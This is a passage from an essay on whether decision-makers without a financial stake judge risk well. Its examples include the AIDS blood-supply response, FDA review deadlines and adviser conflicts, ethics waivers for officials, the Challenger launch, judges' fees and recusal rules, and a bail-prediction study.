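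Blood bankers had some reason to trust their volunteer donors. The social scientist Richard Titmuss had argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that payment made blood more dangerous, because donors who needed the money would hide their illnesses. The higher rate of hepatitis in paid donors' blood supported his argument.

*HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reconstructs the response to AIDS. In July 1982 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks disease, reported AIDS-like illness in three people with haemophilia. In December it described a baby who had fallen ill after transfusions, including one from a donor who later developed AIDS. On 4 January 1983, CDC scientists met blood bankers, plasma companies and others in Atlanta and urged suppliers to turn away donors from groups at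 high risk, including gay men and people who injected drugs. There was no test for the AIDS virus yet, so they also proposed testing blood for signs of past hepatitis B, because most people with AIDS had been infected with it too.

In December, Alpha Therapeutic, a plasma company, had begun to question donors and exclude those at high risk, and the plasma industry's trade association recommended similar steps in late January. The main blood bank organisations were more hesitant. In a joint statement on 13 January, they supported asking donors about AIDS symptoms but advised against asking about their sexual orientation. In March the government asked people at high risk not to give blood. Blood banks then handed out leaflets and relied largely on donors to exclude themselves. Very few adopted any substitute test that year.

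The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that the evidence in January 1983 was strong enough to justify both excluding high-risk donors and testing for hepatitis B. It judged that blood bank officials and federal authorities had repeatedly chosen the least aggressive option they could defend. Some companies with shareholders tightened donor selection sooner than the nonprofits did.

The companies did badly on heat treatment. Heating clotting factor can make the viruses in it harmless, and the committee thought that manufacturers might have developed such a process before 1980 if they had tried harder to prevent hepatitis. Many people with haemophilia would then have escaped HIV. Heating also destroys some of the clotting factor, so each dose requires more plasma and costs more to make. Walt Bogdanich and Eric Koli reported in the *New York Times* in 2003 that one manufacturer, Cutter,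 kept selling unheated product in Asia and Latin America for over a year after introducing a heated version in 1984.

More than half of the roughly 16,000 Americans with haemophilia became infected, as did more than 12,000 people who had received transfusions. We can't tell from these totals which suppliers were more careful, because someone with haemophilia might use plasma from many thousands of donors in a year, and many of the infections happened before anyone knew of the danger.

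The dates and decisions are well documented, but motives are harder to establish. Blood banks feared shortages, which losing donors would have made worse. Gay men were among their regular volunteers, and gay organisations objected to questions they saw as discriminatory. Plasma companies could replace a donor by paying someone else, and a single infected donor could ruin a large and valuable batch. The companies may have screened sooner because screening cost them less and protected more of their stock, not because they cared more about patients. They were also slow to adopt heat treatment when it threatened to raise their costs.

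On this reading, blood bankers had reason to doubt the danger even without shares. Their mission was to keep hospitals supplied, and they believed that volunteers gave safe blood. Both made the CDC's warning unwelcome, much as people given a role in a mock lawsuit saw the other side's evidence as weak. This is an inference, since nobody recorded the blood bankers' private estimates of the risk. Some may have judged the danger correctly and still thought a blood shortage would kill more people.

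Outside money could also influence a nonprofit. The National Hemophilia Foundation, which advised patients to keep using clotting factor, received funds from the companies that made it. The committee thought these payments had seriously damaged the foundation's credibility, although they are not proof that the companies influenced its advice.

One blood bank, Stanford University's, went further than the CDC's critics thought necessary. In July 1983 it began testing donations for an abnormal balance of immune cells, a common sign of AIDS, and threw away blood that failed. Like the others, it was a nonprofit that relied on volunteer donors, so neither of those things had ruled out a more careful response.

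## Do salaried officials judge risk well?

Government officials who license drugs, inspect banks or approve rocket launches usually earn a fixed salary, and the law generally forbids them to profit from what they decide. They are probably the largest group of people who judge risk without a financial stake. Governments chose this arrangement after long experience with officials who had a financial stake in their decisions.

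### From fees to salaries

Many American officials in the nineteenth century earned money from each decision they made. In *Against the profit motive*, Parrillo (2013) traces how salaries replaced these payments between 1780 and 1940. Some payments came from people who wanted a service, such as an immigrant who paid a court clerk for citizenship papers. Others were bounties for actions unwelcome to the people they affected. Prosecutors received a fee for each conviction, and tax investigators kept a share of the unpaid tax they found. Some judges also lived on fees.

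Fees for services made officials too eager to please, since a clerk paid for each new citizen had little reason to turn an applicant away. One of Parrillo's chapters presents salaries as the way to get a government "capable of saying 'no'". Bounties made officials too severe. A prosecutor, for example, could earn more from dozens of petty convictions than from one serious case. People who saw tax collectors as bounty hunters were also less willing to cooperate with them, so salaries were meant to restore public trust as well as to improve decisions.

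A salary removes both temptations, but it gives the official no reason to find out which answer is right. In a review of the book *Against the Profit Motive*, Ariens stresses how hard it was for governments to create effective incentives that did not lead to corruption.

### Conflict-of-interest law

A salaried official can still own shares. Section 208 of the US criminal code deals with this by requiring executive branch employees to withdraw from any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their finances (Office of Government Ethics, 2016, *5 C.F.R. Part 2640*). The rule also covers the finances of a spouse or minor child, and of any organisation where the employee is negotiating for a job. It does not apply to the president, the vice-president or members of Congress.

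An official who does not want to withdraw can sell the stake. The ethics office can issue a certificate that postpones the tax on the sale if the official reinvests the money in something neutral, such as government bonds. A waiver instead lets the official keep the stake and take part. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale in the United States, applied two tests when it granted waivers to its outside advisers. One was whether the interest was too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity, and the other was whether the need for the person's services outweighed the conflict.

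To apply the first test, someone must judge how large a stake has to be before it sways a person. The experiments on biased judgment give little help, since they found bias when people had only a few pounds at stake and when they had no stake beyond an assigned role.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received conflict-of-interest waivers in 2025. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, had divested more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). A White House memo of 5 March then waived any conflict over general policy on digital assets (The Lever, *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*). Another waiver covered his AI investments. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his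 firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI (Michigan Public, 2025).

Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. A White House spokeswoman replied that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts, according to the investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The investigation adds that his public filings omit the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales, so outsiders cannot tell whether he profited.

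These documents show a conflict of interest as the National Academies committee defines it, but they don't show that any decision was biased. Investors may buy shares because they expect AI to do great good, and they would still expect that after selling them. Full divestment would have removed one possible reason for his views, but it might not have changed them.

Divestment also takes time. Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, received a certificate to sell his shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 December 2025. Four days later, his department announced a further agreement with xAI. Ethics filings show that he sold the shares in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. He therefore still held the stake when the department announced the agreement, though these dates don't establish what part he played in it.

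### Blame for visible and invisible harm

The FDA sharply restricts its reviewers' holdings in drug companies, so money should have little direct influence on their decisions, but blame may have a great deal. If a reviewer approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, and their families can sue and testify to Congress. Patients who die because a reviewer delayed a drug that would have saved them die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. In the 1970s, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings on its approvals were too frequent to count.

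Suppose a new drug will save 1,000 lives if it is safe and kill 2,000 people if it is not. Approving it saves lives on average if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1,000 ÷ 3,000, or about 33%. But an official who wants to minimize blame, and who expects 20 times as much for each death from an approved drug as for each death from delay, will approve it only if that chance is below 1,000 ÷ 41,000, or about 2.4%. At a 10% chance, the official will reject the drug, although approving it would save a net 700 lives on average.

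Caution of this kind has also saved people. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. The company pressed her repeatedly for more than a year. By then doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kelsey's salary didn't depend on her decision, which probably made it easier to keep refusing.

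The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's behaviour depends heavily on how it appears to Congress, doctors, patients and drug companies. An unsafe approval damages the agency's reputation for protecting the public and is hard to undo, whereas the agency can end a delay at any time. But patients can draw attention to delays, as AIDS activists did in the 1980s when they demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The bias towards refusal is therefore likely to be weaker where patients are organised and know that a drug exists.

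In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting useful ones. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. They calculated that the best threshold would be roughly 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the FDA is far too cautious about some diseases and slightly too permissive about others, which a general fear of blame cannot explain by itself.

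### Approvals before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. It now aims to decide on most priority drugs within 6 months and other new drugs within 10. No reviewer receives a share of the fees, but the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed too many deadlines.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to prove unsafe. After the FDA pointed out errors in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Those percentages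 represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which covered more years and more outcomes, found that approvals piled up just before the deadline, which they had not done before 1992. For priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that the rush cut short the final discussions, when officials settle label warnings and plans for managing side effects.

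Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute these results in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs and still contained clear errors. Drugs that reach a deadline may also be harder to judge from the start, which could make them both slower to review and more likely to cause trouble.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) also found a similar pattern, but where no fees or formal targets were at stake. Drug approvals around the world surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. About 20% of approvals came in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with the 8% or so expected if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents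 and deaths. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators hurry to meet internal benchmarks for finished work.

Fear of approving unsafe drugs would not produce this pattern alone. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, an official facing a deadline can often reject an application and send the work back to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation. Officials who seem too cautious when delays go unnoticed may hurry to meet a deadline, because everyone can see at once that it was missed, while the harm from a rushed approval may take years to appear.

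Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, launched a voucher programme that set a much faster review timetable of one to two months for chosen drugs. Peter Stein, former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called this almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS reported in *DIA*. Makary resigned in May 2026, and the agency quietly shelved the programme later that year, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

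Beasley reported in *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics* that former FDA officials have also complained that Makary or his department heads personally made key decisions on drugs and vaccines. A spokesperson for the health department denied that politics had displaced science. A fixed salary protects a reviewer from temptation by drug companies but gives much less protection against a superior who wants a particular answer.

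### Advisers with ties to drug companies

The FDA often asks committees of outside scientists to vote on a drug. These advisers are not ordinary salaried officials, but their votes allow an unusually good comparison because people with and without financial ties hear the same evidence and answer the same question in the same meeting.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and analysed the votes at the 76 that held a suitable yes-or-no vote on a drug. Members with any tie to an affected company were 10% more likely to favour the drug than other members at the same meeting. Removing their votes would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings, but would not have reversed the result at any of them.

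A simple profit motive does not explain these votes. Members with ties to a competitor should have gained from a rejection, yet they were 20% more likely to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the drug's maker, known as the sponsor, were 26% less likely to vote for it, but that estimate comes from only 11 meetings, and the true difference could easily have been zero or in the other direction. Ties may partly be a sign that a scientist works closely with industry and thinks well of new drugs in general.

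Pham-Kanter (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the figure was 1.16, which could be due to chance. Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds.

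| Member's ties | Odds of a favourable vote, relative to members without ties | Chance of a favourable vote, if it is 60% without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 88% |

Someone who earns fees from several competing firms may receive more industry money than someone who advises only one, but has less reason to favour any of them. Similarly, in the experiment, advisers on a flat fee still valued a company in their own client's favour. This suggests that rules based only on payment size could miss the most worrying ties.

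The figure for advisory boards may overstate their influence, because companies can invite scientists who already admire their drugs. Scientists with financial ties may also have more expertise, as *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out, so barring them all could leave a committee less able to spot danger. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting about a diabetes drug's effects on the heart that had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

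Biased votes sometimes change the outcome. In 2005 a committee considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, after evidence emerged that such drugs could cause heart attacks. Members who had received consulting fees from any of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

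Some advisers' ties are less direct. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) observe in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given less attention to the patient and consumer representatives on its committees. Such a representative may take no money from a drug company but belong to a charity that depends on one for funding.

### The revolving door

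Some officials leave for jobs in the industries they oversaw, a practice critics call the revolving door. Conflict-of-interest law applies once an official starts negotiating with an employer, but the hope of a job can influence decisions long before that. Federal salaries cluster just below the threshold for restrictions, but this does not show which way that hope pushes officials' decisions.

The prospect of a job at a firm seems to make patent examiners more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners at the US patent office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The extra patents also appeared to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.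 It would be hard to explain why leniency rose and fell with hiring if examiners were simply joining firms whose inventions they admired.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US laws on shares and company accounts, show nearly the opposite pattern. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 of the agency's lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Lawyers who later moved to private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, although those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

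The difference may come from which skills each employer values and can observe. A law firm that defends companies against the agency benefits from hiring someone who can build a strong case, and a hard-fought lawsuit shows that skill publicly. A firm that files patent applications gains from each approval it receives, and may see little value in an examiner's talent for finding faults. An official who assesses a rare danger is probably more like the examiner, because when a warning prevents an accident, future employers see no evidence of the official's skill.

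Officials can be lenient without any such hope. Many American banks alternate between federal and state supervisors on a fixed schedule, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this to compare how the two groups rated the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. In states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid on time.

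Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state supervisors were protecting their chances of a job in banking but found none. State supervisors appeared to give more weight to the local economy, which a tougher rating might hurt by making a bank lend less, and they sometimes had fewer resources than federal supervisors. Both groups earned salaries and had no stake in the banks, yet they reached systematically different judgments about the same institutions, apparently because they disagreed about whose losses mattered and differed in how closely they could examine the banks.

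### The *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. NASA managers challenged the advice. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

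Thiokol had a lot of money at stake. NASA was one of its main customers and was considering buying boosters from a second supplier. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. But an accident was also bad for the company, which later gave up $10 million in fees. The engineers who objected were paid by the same company, and opposing its managers and its customer could only put their careers at risk.

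The NASA managers earned government salaries and would not have profited from a launch. But their agency had promised Congress a cheap and frequent shuttle service, with 24 flights a year by 1990, and had flown only nine in 1985. Delays threatened the agency's reputation and perhaps its budget.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman also noted that about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets of all types had failed. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

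Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding. Or they may have believed their own figure, which would mean they had misjudged the risk and would suggest that they hardly talked to their engineers. He did not settle which explanation was right, and neither requires any manager to have had a personal financial stake.

The flight record gave them little reason to doubt themselves. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and the previous 24 had all returned safely. Even if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%. Some of those flights had come back with damaged seals, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that each safe return made the damage seem more normal. In her account, managers and engineers gradually accepted a fault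 that the original design did not allow, and most of them broke no rules in doing so.

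## What does the demand for disinterested judges show?

Judges are salaried officials too, but American law is stricter about their money than about almost anyone else's. A federal judge who owns a single share in a company may not hear that company's cases, while an executive branch official can sometimes get a waiver to take part in a decision despite a financial holding. Lawyers have debated the reasons for such rules for more than four centuries, and researchers have studied how judges behave with and without money at stake.

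### A temptation to the average person

In 1606 Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, began to practise in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College's censors fined him and later sent him to prison, and he sued. Chief Justice Sir Edward Coke ruled for him in *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610). Among his reasons was that the censors could not be judges in a case where they were also parties and would take half the fine. This objection applied whether or not they had judged Bonham's medical knowledge correctly.

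The modern American rule comes from *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a U.S. Supreme Court case that began in a village court during Prohibition. The mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, population 1,104, tried people from across the county for alcohol offences, without a jury. He fined the man who brought the challenge $100 and received $12 in costs for convicting him, a little over $200 in today's money. He would have received nothing for an acquittal. The village also kept part of the fines, and the mayor had told voters that he would continue the "liquor court" only if the village needed the money.

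The justices overturned the conviction without deciding whether the mayor had judged the evidence wrongly. They accepted that some mayors would ignore $12, but held that a procedure is unfair if it could tempt an ordinary person, sitting as judge, to convict on too little evidence.

In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to an Ohio mayor who received none of the money. His court's fines and fees supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968, and he was responsible for the village's finances. The majority thought this could tempt him much as a personal payment would, and that a new trial before another judge would not fix the problem. Two dissenting justices argued that the mayor had no direct financial stake, and they would not assume that mayors would break their oaths.

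The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) extended the principle to gratitude. A West Virginia jury had ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all his other supporters combined. Benjamin refused three times to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that reversed the verdict. He said he had looked for bias in himself and found none. The justices did not question his sincerity, but ruled 5–4 that he should have stepped aside, because judges can misread their own motives and nobody else can easily check them. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that a "probability of bias" was too vague a standard.

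When the West Virginia court reheard the case later that year without Benjamin, it reversed the verdict again, by 4 to 1, so his presence may have made no difference to who won. The rule against judges with a stake can still be sensible, because a judge is usually easy to replace. If a stake would sway one judge in twenty, barring all twenty removes nineteen fair judges, but the parties lose almost nothing if equally able colleagues can take their cases. In *Tumey* the justices noted that other officers without a stake were available. The same rule does much more harm where the person with the stake is one of the few who understand the danger.

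### Judges who lived on plaintiffs' fees

Until the nineteenth century, English judges earned part of their income from litigants' fees, and many American officials outside the courts likewise earned fees from the people they dealt with. Three English courts could hear most disputes over contracts and injuries, and the plaintiff chose among them. Judges collected the fee whoever won, so they earned more by attracting more plaintiffs. Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, argues that this gave judges a reason to make law that plaintiffs liked. In 1797, fees made up 37% of the income of the chief justice of King's Bench, one of the three courts, and 19% of his junior colleagues' income.

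The law of the time was hard on defendants. Until Parliament changed the rule in 1705, a debtor who had repaid a loan but had no written receipt could be forced to pay again. Chancery, a separate court, could order a plaintiff to stop pursuing such a claim. It also charged fees, which gave it a reason to help defendants.

Parliament took fees away from most judges in 1799. Klerman collected the leading contract and injury cases cited in three modern books and found that plaintiffs won 69% of them from 1600 to 1798 but only 57% from 1800 to 1872. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But their success rate had already fallen to 54% in the last quarter-century before the reform, a decline Klerman attributes mainly to a cluster of King's Bench decisions in the early 1790s. Across all reported cases, plaintiffs did worse in King's Bench in 1800 than in 1798, but slightly better in Common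 Pleas, its main rival. Railways and factories also led to new claims in the nineteenth century, which judges might have resisted however they were paid.

Fees may have had benefits too. Adam Smith believed that competition for fees made English courts quicker and fairer, and *Rivalry and superior dispatch*, an article on the same courts, found real competition and consent in many areas of law. A salary gives judges less reason to favour plaintiffs than fees do, but it also gives them less reason to work quickly.

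### Courts that depend on fines

American judges rarely earn money from a conviction now, but their towns often do. The average city with its own court raises over $28 per resident in fines and fees, compared with just under $13 in the average city without one, according to *Municipal Reliance on Fine and Fee Revenues*. That gap alone proves little, since cities that want the money may be more likely to set up courts.

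*Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (Mughan and Singla, 2023) uses a better comparison from Indiana, where cities learn how much property tax they may collect only after they have finished their budgets, so some discover an unplanned shortfall. Police in those cities then wrote more traffic tickets, but only if the city had its own court and so kept much of the money. Judges also became quicker to suspend the licences of drivers who had not paid, which pressures drivers to pay. For each 1% increase in the city's need for revenue, judges waited three days less.

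Neither the police nor the judges could keep the fines for themselves. They may have cared about the town's services, or feared for their budgets and jobs. According to the Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group, officials in Ferguson, Missouri, spent years urging the police chief and the municipal judge, both political appointees, to raise more revenue. A decision-maker with no personal stake can still respond to the organisation's need for money.

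New Orleans judges had an even closer connection to the money. Whenever the magistrate Henry Cantrell required a defendant to buy a commercial bail bond, part of its value went to a fund for the judges' expenses, including their staff and office supplies. Cantrell helped to manage the fund. According to the judgment in *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019), bond fees covered 20% to 25% of its spending. Adrian Caliste, arrested for a misdemeanour, needed more than two weeks to raise the roughly $600 for a bond.

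The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this arrangement violated defendants' rights. WWNO, a New Orleans radio station, reported that Louisiana later passed a law meant to remove the conflict. The court based its ruling on temptation, so it did not settle whether Cantrell would have set lower bail if the fund had received nothing.

### Shares in the companies before the court

Federal judges must withdraw from a case if they, a spouse or a minor child have a financial interest, "however small", in one of the parties. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* found that 131 judges had broken this rule in 685 cases between 2010 and 2018. About two-thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest, according to The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases*.

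That proportion cannot show bias without a comparison, because large companies can afford good lawyers and may win most of their cases even before judges who own none of their shares. A fair test would compare rulings on the same companies by judges with and without shares, which is feasible because federal courts usually assign cases at random.

Many judges may not have known they had a conflict. Some blamed faulty office procedures, and others did not realise that the rule covered a spouse's shares or an account run by a money manager, according to ABA Journal's *To recuse or not*. The rule was clear, and courts had introduced conflict-screening software after a similar exposé in 2006, but judges still broke the rule hundreds of times. In 2022 Congress required judges to publish their financial disclosures online, where litigants can check them.

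A judge's financial stake in a single case can be tiny. Suppose a judge owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $100 billion. If the judge orders the company to pay $100 million, the company loses a thousandth of its value and the judge loses about $10. A rule against any holding covers many such harmless cases, but it spares courts from deciding how much money would sway a particular judge. Its main benefit may be to public confidence.

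### What a salary leaves in place

Many American state judges must win elections to keep their jobs. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 sentences for serious crimes in Pennsylvania, where trial judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years. Sentences grew longer as a judge's next vote approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to this effect, an average of roughly 30 to 45 days per case.

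Their explanation is that voters pay little attention to courts but notice when a judge lets off someone who goes on to commit another crime, and rarely hear about a sentence that was too long. No single sentence changes a judge's pay, but losing the vote would end the salary and the career. Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker later looked for the same pattern in ten states and found it in some but not in others.

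Federal judges have life tenure, which removes this pressure, and they earn the same salary however many cases they hear. Yet *Forum Selling* (Reilly and Klerman, 2016) argues that some of them compete for cases by making their courts attractive to plaintiffs, for reasons such as prestige and benefits to the local area. Its best-known example is the Eastern District of Texas, where judges made it harder for companies accused of infringing patents to end a case before trial or move it elsewhere. In 2015, this court received more than 40% of new American patent suits.

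*Forum Selling Abroad* draws on interviews with lawyers, judges and court officials to describe similar competition in Germany. Court administrators there can use promotion and resources to reward judges who attract cases, so judges compete for career reasons as well as for prestige.

The Texas judges' motives are harder to establish than their procedures. The judges may have enjoyed the influence, or thought that patent owners deserved a quick trial. Klerman observed in his earlier article that judges who believe their own decisions are just will want to hear as many cases as possible. Judges who want power can therefore feel that they are serving the public.

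In *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize?* (1993), the legal scholar and federal appeals judge Richard Posner argued that judges maximize the same thing everybody else does. Because life tenure and a fixed salary remove most of the usual rewards and punishments, he compared federal judges to the staff of a nonprofit. In his view, they care about leisure, reputation, popularity and not being overruled, and they enjoy casting a vote that counts. He also compared judging to a game. People who like chess don't enjoy moving the pieces illegally, and many judges find that ignoring the law to get the result they want spoils the satisfaction of the work.

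This account explains how disinterested judges can be conscientious without being saints. It also suggests that a taste for leisure may lead a judge to leave a difficult question to someone else, and that concern for reputation encourages good decisions only when the relevant audience can recognise them. But Posner lists too many motives to yield firm predictions, so his account is more useful as a warning.

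### Bail

Judges usually come closest to assessing a danger when they decide on bail, because they must predict soon after an arrest what the defendant will do if released before trial. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) examined these predictions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judges were salaried and had no financial stake in the outcome. State law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. They released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those missed a court date.

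The researchers trained a computer program to predict missed court dates from the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age. They then compared its choices with the judges' on cases they had not used to train it. This comparison was difficult because nobody knew what jailed defendants would have done if released.

To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones, since cases were assigned to judges more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can take the 90 released by the lenient judges, have the program choose the 10 riskiest to jail, and count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. They know those outcomes because the lenient judges released all 80. If fewer of these defendants missed court than of the 80 released by the strict judges, the program chose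 better than the strict judges did.

The program did choose better than the strict judges, who had picked their extra detainees from across the range of predicted risk rather than just jailing the next-riskiest defendants. In a wider simulation, the program could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by 41.9% without more missed dates. The simulation also assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records.

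Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released missed a court date. Fear of blame can't easily explain that mistake. A judge who worries about headlines will jail more people, and one who worries about crowded jails will jail fewer, but either should jail the riskiest defendants first. These judges were ranking defendants in the wrong order. A financial stake, like fear of blame, can change how much risk a judge accepts, and removing the stake can reverse that change, but it would not improve the ranking.

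Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to imitate the judges. It outperformed them, apparently because it followed their usual practice and left out whatever had swayed them on a particular day. Judges could see a defendant's manner and whether relatives had come to court, but on balance such impressions seem to have misled them. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) pointed out that judges also made a more consistent error. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people accused of something minor and too harsh with low-risk people accused of something serious.

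Several objections limit these conclusions. Judges may have had good aims that were not built into the program, such as sparing a parent who would lose a job, or detaining someone likely to be violent despite the letter of state law. Kleinberg and colleagues still found large gains when they repeated the analysis with other outcomes, including violent crime, but outcome data do not measure mercy. Records of new arrests also partly reflect where police patrol, although this is less of a problem for missed court dates.

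Better predictions may also change little in practice. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly before judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. Kentucky's tool was much simpler than the New York program, so this is better evidence about judges' habits than about what a good prediction could achieve.

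The New York study did not include judges who profited from bail, so it cannot show how much worse they would have done. It does show that people with no financial stake can make the same kind of risk judgment thousands of times and still make large errors. Part of the difficulty was that judges got little feedback. A judge who jails someone harmless never finds out, and one who releases someone dangerous may not hear about it unless the case reaches the news.

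### The safeguards around judges

Courts combine disinterest with other safeguards. In an ordinary trial, each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's evidence, and the judge hears both. Judges often have to explain important rulings in writing, and a higher court can reverse those rulings. A party who suspects bias can ask the judge to withdraw from the case. These safeguards also work against motives other than money, since a higher court can correct an error whether it came from greed, vanity or haste.

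The same protections are much weaker in bail hearings. The hearings often last only a few minutes, the defence has had little time to prepare, and a defendant may have spent weeks in jail before an appeal succeeds. The errors in New York therefore came from judges who were disinterested but worked without most of the usual courtroom checks.

A chief executive who has given up shares is usually in a similar position or a weaker one. The people who explain the danger work for the chief executive, and nobody represents those whom an accident would harm. The chief executive may also have spent years on the project, whereas judges do not choose or build the cases they decide. A higher court can free a prisoner after a wrongful conviction, but deaths from an accident cannot be undone.

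## When the money is gone, do power and status take its place?

The Texas judges who attracted so many patent cases had no shares to profit from, but they may have enjoyed the influence. One objection to divestment is that executives will behave the same way. If they can no longer get rich from a dangerous project, they may still pursue it for power or fame, and the public will be no safer.

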